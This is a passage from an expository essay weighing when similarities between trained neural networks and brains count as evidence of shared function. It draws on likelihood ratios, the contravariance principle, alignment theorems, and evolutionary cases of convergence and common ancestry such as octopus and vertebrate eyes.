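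The same paper treats distributional learning as a serious possibility but doesn't settle how the brain's circuits would implement it. One group of cells in the striatum learns mainly from positive errors and another mainly from negative errors, and the two could share a single error signal or each have their own. In 2025, Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues found that in mice one of these groups represents the upper part of the reward distribution and the other the lower part. This strengthens the distributional account in the regions they studied. But the account depends on dopamine there signaling prediction errors, because the "good news" and "bad news" in the comparison are prediction errors. If dopamine were shown to signal something else, the account would fail, no matter how independently the engineers had arrived at their algorithm.

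## Why should two systems arriving separately at the same solution count as evidence?

The unequal responses of dopamine cells in mice are good evidence of a likeness to distributional learning, while the word "attention" is almost no evidence of a likeness to human attention. The difference lies in how surprising each finding would be if the two parts did *not* do the same job. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false:

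$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

Here $F$ is the hypothesis that two parts have the same function, and $E$ is the likeness found between them. Multiplying the odds on $F$ before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real network and a real brain, so the figures in the examples below are illustrative.

Suppose engineers give the name "attention" to 30% of the components that work like human attention, and also to 30% of comparable components that don't. The ratio is 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the name doesn't change the odds that a component works like human attention. If engineers choose names with a little care, the second figure might be 25%, but the ratio would still be only 1.2.

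A built-in resemblance also has a likelihood ratio near 1. The game-playing network DQN would have a store of past experience whether or not the hippocampus replays experience to learn, so the probability of finding the store is 1 in both cases. Finding it therefore doesn't raise the odds of a shared function, though those odds may already have been high.

Suppose nobody built the likeness in. Its probability might be 0.6 if the functions match, since two parts can do the same job in ways that look different in recordings, and 0.05 if they don't, since unrelated systems sometimes look alike by accident. The ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, which turns even odds into odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. The ratio is high mainly because an accidental likeness is so improbable. Raising 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the ratio only to 18, whereas raising 0.05 to 0.3 would cut it to 2.

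### Inheritance and repeated searching

Suppose there is a 30% chance that both systems took the feature from a common source, such as data made by humans, and would show it whatever their functions. In the other 70% of cases the earlier figures apply. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.72}{0.335} \approx 2.1$$

A probability of 50% now rises to only 68%. The possibility of inheritance adds 0.3 to both the numerator and the denominator, and in the denominator it is much larger than the 0.035 that comes from accidental likeness. A researcher therefore gains much more by ruling out a common source than by showing that the likeness is a little closer.

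Two systems can face the same task and still count as independent, because a task shapes a system through function. It rules out designs that can't do the job, so any similarity it produces is in how the systems do the job. Shared data, by contrast, can put a feature into both systems even if the feature does nothing in one of them.

Searching for matches can weaken the evidence as much as inheritance can. Suppose two systems have no common source, and a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons and reports finding a match. If the functions differ and each comparison has a 5% chance of matching anyway, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. If the functions are the same, at least one match is practically certain. A reported match is therefore about 1/0.64, or 1.6, times as likely if the functions are the same as if they differ. If a shared function could be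 detected in only one of the 20 comparisons, that ratio would fall to about 1.3.

A full report of the same search would be far more informative than "at least one matched", which is true whether 1 or 12 out of 20 matched. On these figures, 12 matches would favour a shared function by billions to one, and a single match would be strong evidence against it.

Researchers can find a chance match without deliberately searching for one, because each choice of layer, architecture or random starting weights is another opportunity for a match. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed several different internal structures, although the units producing one slow rhythm stayed much the same from run to run. A resemblance between those units and a brain circuit would not depend on a lucky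 choice of run, as a resemblance found in only one run out of ten might.

### Why a hard task might leave few solutions

The ratio does not include the odds we should assign before looking for a likeness. Cao and Yamins give a reason to start with high odds when both systems can do something difficult. According to their *contravariance principle*, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike.

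They contrast telling apart two simple geometric shapes on a plain grey background with sorting real photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. A network might do the first by measuring the dark area or by checking whether one particular corner is dark, and neither method has to resemble anything in a brain. To do the second, it must distinguish many similar things while ignoring changes in distance and viewing angle, so most simple tricks fail.

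Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B, so the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. They admit that the principle is a tautology, because adding requirements cannot increase the number of systems that meet them all. They still draw practical advice from it for neuroscientists, who often simplify a task to understand it thoroughly. A simplified task may have many unrelated solutions, so we may learn little about the animal from a model that solves it.

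The definition can't rank every pair of tasks. A system that recognises faces may be unable to recognise voices, and vice versa, so neither task is harder in this sense. The tautology also establishes only that harder tasks have fewer solutions, not that those solutions are more alike. Suppose five designs are numbered 1 to 5 along a line, with similar designs next to each other. An easy task accepts all five, and two different designs picked at random differ by 2 on average. If a harder task accepts only designs 1 and 5, there are fewer solutions, but they differ by 4. Whether the solutions to a hard task are similar is therefore an empirical question about that task.

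In one precise sense, a more demanding task does make systems more alike. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that systems similar on a detailed task are also similar on any coarser task derived from it. Two systems that agree about the breeds of dogs, for example, will agree about which animals are dogs. If the task is to reconstruct the entire input, both systems must keep all of its information, while for any lesser task they may discard different irrelevant details. But this result concerns the information that systems hold, and two systems could process the same information by different steps.

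Cao and Yamins also describe four evolutionary histories and ask which would make a network resemble a brain. In the first, only one evolutionary path could have led to an animal that can do the task. In the second, several distant lineages arrived at the ability in much the same way, because the task allows no other. In both cases, a network that does the task should look like the brain. In the third and fourth, the task allows several quite different solutions. Either these all evolved in different animals, or only one evolved, by historical accident. There is then no particular reason to expect a network to resemble the brain.

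If biologists see only one solution in nature, they can't easily tell whether the task requires it or it arose by historical accident. A trained network helps because it is a fresh attempt at the task. If fresh attempts keep arriving at the animal's solution, historical accident becomes a poor explanation. Biologists can also test this by comparing lineages.

### Would the match otherwise be a miracle?

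Networks trained only on labelled photographs, and never on brain recordings, can predict activity in several visual areas of the monkey brain. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be a wild coincidence if the training task and the general architecture were unrelated to how those areas work. They model their reasoning on the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.

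Cao and Yamins base their idea of a good prediction on the philosopher Ronald Giere's account of the discovery of DNA's structure. If Watson and Crick's model was right, X-ray photographs should show a particular pattern of spots, and if the real structure was quite different, that pattern was unlikely, so the likelihood ratio was high. Cao and Yamins argue that predicting neural responses is difficult in the same way, and they cite comparisons in which untrained networks, shallower networks, the wrong layers and even neurons from other brain areas all predicted less well.

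These comparisons are the right kind of evidence because they estimate how good a match would be without the relevant similarity. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that even untrained networks with good architectures often predict brain activity well above chance, so only the improvement that comes with training could be surprising.

A high ratio alone also doesn't make a hypothesis probable. With a ratio of 12, a hypothesis that starts at 10% rises to 57%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 11%. People who ignore the starting probability commit the *base-rate fallacy*, as a doctor does when trusting a positive test for a disease without asking how rare the disease is. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, says the no-miracles argument commits this fallacy and sees no realistic hope of rescuing it. Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the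 Base Rate Fallacy*, use the same point to explain why the two sides in the debate over scientific theories talk past each other. Without an agreed base rate, the success of science as a whole can't settle the debate, and they expect more from arguments about particular theories.

Others have defended the argument. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection treats a theory as a random draw from a population of theories, which the argument does not do. Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, find that Howson's objection defeats only one version of the argument. The surviving version considers how often theories in a field succeed, as well as the success of the individual theory.

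That idea carries over to networks quite well. Keep the figures of 0.6 and 0.05, and suppose that half of all the networks that can do a task turn out to match the brain. If $p$ is the share of them that have the same function as the brain area, then

$$0.6p + 0.05(1 - p) = 0.5$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.82. If only a tenth of the networks matched, $p$ would be about 0.09. So the frequency of matches can supply the missing base rate. There is some evidence of this kind, since Yamins and Nayebi point to studies of vision, hearing and language in which the networks that did better at a task also tended to predict the brain better. But 20 variants of a single architecture are not 20 independent cases, and the calculation relies on someone having estimated the 0.05 correctly.

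The contravariance principle could also supply the base rate. If hard tasks have few and similar solutions, most networks that solve one will share functions with the brain. But the principle then needs support from evidence other than the match in question, because inferring the principle from a match and then using it to raise the odds that the match is real counts the same evidence twice.

### From matching layers to matching units

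Yamins and Nayebi formalize part of the contravariance principle. They start with two ways to compare a layer of network A with a layer of network B, both using each unit's total before the nonlinear step. The layers have *weak alignment* if a linear mapping, with constants added, turns A's totals into B's. This is an exact version of the mapping that researchers fit when they measure neural predictivity. The layers have *strong alignment* if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of order or scale.

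Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve. Suppose each layer has two units. For any input, A's totals are $z_1$ and $z_2$, while B's are $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. A linear mapping turns one pair into the other, but each of B's units mixes both of A's. Now let every unit replace a negative total with zero before passing it on:

| | A's totals | A passes on | B's totals | B passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
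| One input | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Another input | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

A's next layer receives the same numbers for both inputs, so it must respond the same way to both. B's next layer receives different numbers, and it will respond differently if it gives any weight to B's second unit. No mapping could then turn the totals in A's next layer into those in B's, because it would have to turn one set of numbers into two different sets. If B's totals had been $3z_2$ and $2z_1$ instead, there would be no conflict. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step, their units can't be mixed in this way.

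The argument works only for units that make a difference. In a network that sets negative totals to zero, Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis *used* if its total is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives weight to its output. (Each unit is one axis of the space of possible activity in its layer.) They measure a task's difficulty by $m$, the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given general design can do the task to a given standard. If A meets that standard, the two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the earlier of these has $d$ units in A, then their Theorem 1 guarantees that

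$$\text{share of A's units with a counterpart in B} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires using at least $m = 60$ of them, at least 60% of the units must have counterparts. A harder task has a larger $m$, so more units must match. This goes beyond the tautology because it links difficulty to similarity as well as to the number of solutions.

Theorem 1 assumes that the layers are already weakly aligned. To explain why they would be, Yamins and Nayebi prove a second result, called *zippering*. It assumes that two networks are weakly aligned only at a late layer and that their earlier layers are *minimal*, which roughly means that they have no redundant units. Alignment then spreads backwards through the layers, and the units in each earlier layer match one to one.

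For example, suppose a network with two units computes $f(x) = \max(x-1, 0) + 2\max(x-3, 0)$. The function's graph is flat up to 1, then slopes upward, and becomes steeper at 3. Each unit can supply only one bend, so any two-unit network that computes the function must have one unit that bends at 1 and another that bends at 3. We can therefore infer the units from the output. In a deep network, we can use the same reasoning to work back from a layer's totals to the units before it, then to the units before those. But a network with two spare units could add $\max(x-2, 0)$ with one and subtract it with the other. The output would stay the same, but the spare units would have no counterpart in the smaller network, which is why the theorem requires minimal layers.

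The theorem also has exceptions, but they occupy so little of the space of possible weights that a network with randomly drawn weights has no chance of being one. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

They prove approximate versions of both results as well, since two real networks never match exactly. In zippering, an error at the late layer can grow with each step backwards:

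$$\text{share of units matched} \geq 1 - \frac{e^2 \times L^2 \times L^2 \times \cdots}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

Here $e$ is the mismatch at the late layer, $d$ is the number of units in the earlier one, $\theta$ is the accuracy required for a match, and $L$ limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step. The formula includes one factor of $L^2$ for each step, and $L$ generally differs from layer to layer. Suppose $e^2/d$ is 0.001, $\theta$ is 0.9 and $L$ is 2. One step back, the formula guarantees that at least 60% of units match. Two steps back, it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated $L$ for real architectures, so nobody yet knows how many layers the guarantee would cover.

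### Networks with room to spare

Real networks are usually far from minimal, so their hidden activity can vary widely without changing their answers. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the whole training set stayed the same. The researchers also changed networks without affecting the output for any input, for example by duplicating units or by adding units that have no effect on the next layer.

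These networks don't contradict the theorems, which exclude spare units, but they show that when spare units are allowed, equal performance doesn't guarantee much about hidden activity. But Braun and colleagues built the strange solutions on purpose. When they trained the digit network in the ordinary way from small starting weights, its hidden activity did reflect the task.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. The guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on the ratio $m/d$. If the layer of 100 units in the earlier example had 1,000 and the task still needed only 60, the guarantee would fall from 60% to 6%. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio to be moderate or high in many trained networks, mainly because larger language models, given more data and computing power, keep getting better at prediction, which suggests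 that the extra capacity is useful. This argument is plausible but indirect, and they propose testing the claim by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers. They also speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits in brains because these save energy. Braun and colleagues, however, cite models of biological circuits that behave almost identically despite considerable differences in their make-up.

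Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, directly tested how a task's difficulty affects the similarity of networks trained on it. Earlier work, such as *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), had found that networks with identical settings can solve a task in qualitatively different ways. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, on four tasks. One task required a network to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, and another required it to compare two pulses separated by a delay. The researchers made the tasks harder by, for example, adding channels or lengthening the delay. This method fits Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty fairly well, since a network that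 can handle eight channels can also handle three.

As the tasks became harder, the networks' *dynamics*, meaning the way their activity changed over time, became more alike, while their weights became less alike. The researchers found no consistent trend when they compared activity without regard to its order in time. The result for dynamics supports the contravariance principle and is the most relevant to function, because a recurrent network computes through changes in activity. But on average, two networks still differed about ten times as much as two samples of activity from a single network. And neural predictivity usually compares responses to separate stimuli, which is closer to the comparison that showed no consistent trend.

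Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts these findings, because networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order, with different scales, or with redundant units. The order of the units can't explain the findings, since Huang and colleagues allowed for it when they compared weights. Redundant units could, but networks that have them are not minimal, so the zippering theorem wouldn't explain why their dynamics agreed.

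Network size raises a similar problem. Cao and Yamins suggest that a network just large enough for its task should be the most constrained. But when Huang and colleagues held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal features, they found that larger networks agreed more with one another in dynamics, weights and behaviour, which a lack of spare capacity can't explain.

Training itself may account for some of the convergence. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear mapping could predict from the activity of earlier ones. On classic neuroscience tasks, ordinary networks tend to store information in stable states of activity. The penalised networks learned to store it in constantly changing patterns, and they sometimes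 did better in difficult conditions outside their training. The tasks therefore allowed other solutions, but ordinary training was biased towards one kind. A defender of contravariance can answer that these tasks were too easy to rule out the alternatives. Still, when networks trained by the same method agree, the shared method could explain the agreement. This objection is weaker when a network resembles a brain, unless brains learn with a similar bias.

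Braun and colleagues identify resistance to noise in the weights as another pressure that could produce agreement. They prove that in simple linear networks, this pressure forces the hidden activity to reflect the task, while good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs do not. Connections between neurons fluctuate, and methods for training artificial networks often favour small weights, which has a similar effect. Brains and networks might then converge because both face the same task and both need robust solutions.

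### Does a shared architecture bring built-in resemblance back?

Both the contravariance principle and the theorems compare systems of the same general kind. Cao and Yamins say that the task determines which solutions are good only after the type of architecture is fixed. Yamins and Nayebi assume that both networks consist of layers that take weighted sums and then apply the same simple nonlinear function. Their proof allows the networks to differ in width and depth, as long as their steps correspond. For transformers, it establishes matching units only inside certain components, not in the main channel that carries activity from layer to layer. Applying the theorems to a brain requires assuming that the brain has roughly the same form as these networks.

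That assumption does reintroduce some built-in resemblance, beyond the borrowed formula for a single unit. Cao and Yamins mention that the networks they discuss have about as many layers as the visual pathway has areas. If someone then finds that early layers resemble early areas and late layers resemble late ones, part of that order may come from the design.

The calculation for inheritance also applies here. Suppose the architecture alone produces a likeness 40% of the time, regardless of training. Then the ratio falls from 12 to (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6)/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 1.8. But researchers can check an untrained network with the same architecture. If it lacks the feature, the architecture alone was not enough to produce it, and the evidence regains much of its lost strength.

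Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't fully rule out the architecture as the cause of a similarity, because an architecture might make a feature easy to learn from almost any task. Researchers also need to train the same architecture on a different task, and different architectures on the same task. If the similarity disappears when the task changes but remains when the architecture changes, the task is the better explanation.

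Researchers also need to check the measure of similarity. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) replaces the brain with an artificial network whose architecture is known, then tests whether a similarity score can pick out the matching architecture from a set of candidates. The conditions were unusually easy, with no noise and the right answer among the candidates. According to Braun and colleagues, this work still had difficulty matching identical networks trained from different random starting weights. If a score can't separate right from wrong architectures when the answer is known, a high score against a brain is little evidence of which architecture the brain has.

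Braun and colleagues found a related weakness in linear mappings. In their simulations, how well one network predicted another depended less on whether the two computed the same function than on the kind of solution each used. A network whose hidden activity carried a lot of irrelevant information could predict many others, including networks with different functions, but networks that carried less irrelevant information predicted it badly. So the chance of a match without shared function can be well above 0.05 if researchers test the mapping in only one direction.

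In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose testing the mapping between model and brain in both directions, and limiting it to the strictest kind that can still match one animal's brain with another's. To see what such a mapping might look like, they trained copies of one image network from different random starting weights. A linear mapping matched the copies closely before each nonlinear step, only moderately after it, and closely again at the next layer. The zippering theorem takes its name from this pattern.

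When Thobani and colleagues built the nonlinear step into the mapping, it matched corresponding layers better and also distinguished better between different layers. Pairing individual units was too strict to recognise the same layer in two copies of a network, while a seven-layer network used as the mapping was flexible enough to blur the differences between layers. A mapping chosen this way makes accidental matches less likely, so any remaining match is stronger evidence. But the copies had the same architecture and objective, so their agreement shows only that the random start made little difference, not that a brain with a different architecture and history would arrive at the same solution.

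## Is separate arrival stronger evidence than common ancestry?

In the likelihood calculations above, a likeness was much weaker evidence of a shared function when it might have come from a common source. Some biologists and philosophers, however, treat common ancestry as the main reason to think that the same mechanism underlies similar behavior in humans and chimpanzees. Whether this conflicts with the case for convergence depends on what each side is trying to infer.

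### What repeated origins can tell us

Dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved flippers after their ancestors moved into the water. If we know that flippers help dolphins swim, we can infer that they helped ichthyosaurs swim too. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, calls this an *analogous inference*, which projects a pairing of trait and environment from one lineage onto another. He argues that convergences, where they exist, are central to confirming claims about adaptation.

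The claim that a trait is an adaptation has two parts, which Currie separates in *Comparative Thinking in Biology* using the skulls of cats. A cat has an unusually wide gap between its front teeth and its molars. It kills by clamping its jaws on its prey's throat, and the gap leaves room for the windpipe. Calling the gap an adaptation for this way of killing means that it helps the cat do it, and that it spread among ancestral cats *because* it helped. We can check whether the gap helps by studying a living cat. Why it spread is harder to establish from cats alone, because a useful trait may have spread for some other reason. If several unrelated hunters had evolved the same gap along with the same way of killing, other explanations would look much less likely.

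The claim that the gap helps is the only one about function in the causal-role sense. But evidence for the historical claim also supports this one, because natural selection could not have favoured the gap for a job it didn't do.

An analogous inference can fail because selection is limited to the variation a lineage can produce. Currie reports that marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial has evolved a cat-like one. One suggested reason is that marsupial molars emerge one at a time from a single point on each side of the jaw. Another is that a newborn marsupial needs a strong jaw to climb to its mother's pouch, so the jaw must form early and has less freedom to change. On either explanation, a model based on cats would fail for marsupials even if a cat-like skull would be useful to them. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* proposes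 strengthening such inferences by keeping to closely related lineages, whose development is similar, by combining the analogy with other kinds of evidence, or by building one model from many cases.

The advice to keep to close relatives seems to conflict with Powell and Mariscal's *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (2015). The paper starts from a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected a radically different outcome if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again. We can't rerun history, but separate lineages that face the same problem are something like repeated runs of an experiment. Powell and Mariscal accept these lineages as valid repetitions only if they are properly isolated.

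Their example of poor isolation is the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which evolved similar body forms for similar habitats on different islands. The sea kept the populations apart, but the lizards all started with nearly the same developmental system, which may be why they kept producing the same forms. Having many cases doesn't solve the problem. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times. If beetles and ants were accidents of history, these repetitions are weak evidence of what would happen in a world without beetles or ants.

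Powell and Mariscal therefore grade a convergence by its *specificity* (how detailed the likeness is), its *independence* (how little it depends on inherited developmental machinery) and its *scope* (how widespread the conditions for it are). Hearing scores well on these measures. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and vertebrates evolved a structurally similar ear through radically different developmental machinery.

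The two pieces of advice suit different purposes. If we want to infer what a trait does in one lizard, its close relatives are the best guide. If we want to show that a *task* favours a certain solution, we need lineages with as little else in common as possible. Comparing a network with a brain serves the second purpose, but variants of a single network architecture are no more independent of each other than the lizards are.

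### What a family tree can tell us

Suppose humans produce some behaviour B by means of an internal mechanism M. Chimpanzees show B too, but a different mechanism, A, could also produce it. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, asks whether the human case gives us any reason to think that chimpanzees use M. His argument relies on a small family tree:

```
                         +-- humans: B, produced by M
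earlier ancestor --- X --+
(without B)              +-- chimpanzees: B, produced by M or A?
```

Here X is the last common ancestor of the two species. The argument compares the smallest number of evolutionary changes that each hypothesis requires:

1. If chimpanzees use M, one change is enough. M evolved once before X, and both species inherited it.
2. If chimpanzees use A, there must have been at least two changes. M and A may have evolved separately after X, or X may have had one of them and a descendant switched to the other.
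3. The hypothesis that needs fewer changes is the better supported, so we should think that chimpanzees use M.

Sober credits the argument to the primatologist Frans de Waal. De Waal and Ferrari apply it beyond apes in *Towards a bottom-up perspective on animal and human cognition*. They think closely related species that solve similar problems in similar ways probably use similar cognitive mechanisms, whether the species are humans and chimpanzees or squid and octopuses.

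It is fair to ask why evolution should have taken the path with the fewest changes. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, points out that there are many ways to measure the simplicity of an explanation of behaviour, and that they can conflict. An explanation that needs fewer evolutionary changes may attribute a more sophisticated mind to the animal, for instance. Sober doesn't ask us to value simplicity for its own sake. He derives the preference from three assumptions about probability: descendants tend to resemble their ancestors more than chance would predict, no outcome is certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently once they have split. It follows that

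$$P(\text{humans have } M \mid \text{chimpanzees have } M) > P(\text{humans have } M \mid \text{chimpanzees have } A)$$

Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose X was equally likely to have M or A, and each species had a 90% chance of keeping what it inherited and a 10% chance of switching. If chimpanzees have M, the probability that humans have it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If chimpanzees have A, it is 0.18. Humans are therefore about 4.6 times as likely to have M if chimpanzees have it too. For two species that separated much longer ago, the chance of keeping the inherited mechanism might be 60%. The two probabilities would then be 0.52 and 0.48, so finding M in humans would be almost no evidence that the other species has it. De Waal accordingly considers the argument strongest for close relatives.

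The argument also fails if the behaviour is not homologous. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, which biologists have called "slave-making", but most of the species between ants and humans on the family tree do not. The behaviour must have evolved at least twice, so assuming that ants and humans share a mechanism does not reduce the number of evolutionary changes needed to explain it. The same is true if we already know that the two species use different neural machinery for the behaviour.

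A shared behaviour is evidence only for the mechanisms needed to produce it. Humans can think about what others are thinking, and chimpanzees share many human behaviours that don't require this ability. Under Sober's argument, those behaviours are no reason to think chimpanzees have the ability too. Researchers would first have to find chimpanzees doing something that an animal without the ability would not do.

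### The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates

Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of a dark chamber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. Powell and Mariscal judge that the common ancestor probably had no complex eye. The arrangement of lens, chamber and retina is therefore convergent, and it has appeared elsewhere, including in some jellyfish and single-celled organisms.

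Vertebrate and octopus retinas are laid out differently. In a vertebrate, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve cells that process their signals, so light passes through the nerve cells first. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, the light-sensitive cells face the incoming light and their fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot.

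The light-sensitive cells, or *photoreceptors*, also differ in type. The rods and cones of vertebrates are *ciliary* photoreceptors, which hold their pigment in a modified cilium, a hair-like projection from the cell. Octopuses see with *rhabdomeric* photoreceptors, which hold their pigment in tightly packed, finger-like folds of the cell's surface. Light lowers the voltage inside a rod or cone but raises it inside an octopus's photoreceptor.

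Yet the eyes did not evolve wholly independently. Both detect light with pigments from one inherited family of proteins, the opsins. Powell and Mariscal report growing agreement among biologists that the common ancestor already had both types of photoreceptor. It also had Pax-6, a gene that helps start eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and insects.

These shared parts have made the eye a test case in a dispute over *convergence* and *parallelism*. In parallelism, similar traits arise separately, but through developmental machinery that both lineages inherited. Gould thought that inherited genes such as Pax-6 undermined the case that eyes evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that a shared gene matters only if it causes the similarity in question, and Pax-6 doesn't determine what kind of eye an animal grows. When biologists switched on the mouse version of the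 gene in unusual places on fruit flies, the flies grew extra fly eyes, with many small lenses, rather than mouse eyes. The gene can start eye development, but something else must produce the camera-like arrangement.

The inherited photoreceptors are harder to discount, because eyes could not have evolved without light-sensitive cells. Powell and Mariscal think complex eyes would probably evolve again in a world that already had such cells, but they leave open whether the cells themselves would.

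Biologists disagree about whether a sharp line separates convergence from parallelism. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two attempts to draw one fail and that we should accept grey areas. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, calls all separately evolved similarity convergence, partly because it is hard to say when two developmental pathways count as the same. He adds that two lineages might use the same gene because it gave the best result, even though others were available. A shared gene therefore doesn't prove that inherited development forced the outcome. Nearly identical products can also evolve from different genes, as the antifreeze proteins of Arctic cod and a group of Antarctic fishes did.

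Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it can differ between parts of the same organ. The most useful approach is to list what the common ancestor had and ask how much of each similarity was inherited, as one would list what an engineer borrowed from the brain. Inheritance explains why both eyes use opsins, but not why both have a lens in front of a dark chamber.

The same caution applies to brains, because a convergent ability could depend partly on inherited mechanisms. Great apes, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows all use tools to get food, and De Waal and Ferrari accept that they may have evolved this ability separately. But the crow's forebrain may derive from the same structure in an ancestral reptile as the mammalian cortex, although it lacks the cortex's layers.

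### Likeness without adaptation, and adaptation without likeness

Even complete independence would not guarantee that two similar traits do the same job. Losos cites simulations in which lineages that changed only at random still converged quite often. Shared limits on variation can also cause convergence. In salamanders, the number of toes depends partly on how many cells are in the developing limb. Several species evolved smaller bodies or larger cells, which left fewer cells in the limb, and their toes dropped from five to four. This could have happened even if having four toes gave them no advantage.

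A trait can also evolve repeatedly under selection but serve different purposes in different animals. Large canine teeth probably evolved for catching and eating prey in many carnivores, but for defence in some primates. Webbed feet help some salamanders cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many other web-footed salamanders can't do this. Losos therefore recommends testing what the trait enables each animal to do and whether this improves its survival or reproduction.

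Similar pressures may also produce no visible likeness. Burrowing rodents all need to dig, but some use their front legs, some their back legs and some their teeth. In other cases the solutions differ at one level but match at another. Wrasses, for example, are fishes whose differently built jaws can produce the same suction. A researcher who compared only jaw shapes would miss this functional similarity. A low similarity score between a network and a brain could be misleading for the same reason, if the measure picks up details that don't affect the function.

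### Different questions, different evidence

Griffiths gives the main reason to prefer ancestry. In a passage that Currie quotes, he calls similarities due to shared selective function "shallow" and says of them, "The deeper you dig the more things diverge." Octopus and human eyes, for example, both form an image, but their retinas are arranged differently and their photoreceptors respond differently to light. Two vertebrate eyes would be alike in all these respects because vertebrates inherited the whole design.

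Common ancestry is a poorer guide than convergence to what a part is for. The wings of hummingbirds, penguins and kiwis are homologous, but hummingbirds fly with theirs, penguins swim with theirs, and kiwis do neither. Convergence is a better guide because lineages with different starting points are unlikely to share features other than those the job requires. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and cuttlefish appear to remember similar details about what they have eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this kind of memory may have evolved separately in the two because both live with unreliable food supplies. If so, the similarity is good evidence that the memory helps an animal cope with such a supply, but much weaker evidence that a cuttlefish's brain stores the information as a jay's does.

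This division is not absolute, because some tasks are so restrictive that they also determine part of the mechanism. Eardrums in insects and vertebrates are an example. To hear sound in air, an animal needs something that pressure waves can move, and a thin membrane works well. Convergence is evidence about mechanism only to the extent that the task limits the options, and an engineer would have to work out that extent for each task.

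The apparent conflict over common sources also arises because the two arguments start from different knowledge. Sober starts with a mechanism that we have identified in one species and want to attribute to another. He compares this to drawing balls from one urn to learn about a second. If the urns are unconnected, even a thousand draws from one provide no information about the other, so the inference needs a connection such as common ancestry. In the argument from convergence, we have already found a similarity between the two systems and want to explain it. Common ancestry is then a rival explanation to shared function.

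Sober doubts that we can extend conclusions about our own minds to computers. We share no ancestors with them, and he thinks the fact that people build them to produce certain behaviours is arguably no reason to expect similar mechanisms inside. He allows that connections other than ancestry can support such an inference. If influenza is spreading in my town and I have it, my unrelated neighbour is more likely to have it too. A task that both a brain and a network must perform could be such a connection, as could human writing in a network's training data. But a shared task would justify extending conclusions from one system to the other only about the features that the task affects. Forming a sharp image requires some way to focus light, but it doesn't require the voltage in a photoreceptor to fall when light arrives. A biologist who had studied only human eyes would therefore have no good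 reason to expect that fall in an octopus.

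## Were convolutional networks copied from the visual cortex, or did they come to resemble it?

Biologists have to infer what the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had, but the history of convolutional networks is recent and well documented. We can therefore list the features engineers took from the visual cortex and ask how much of the resemblance those features don't explain.

### From cats to AlexNet

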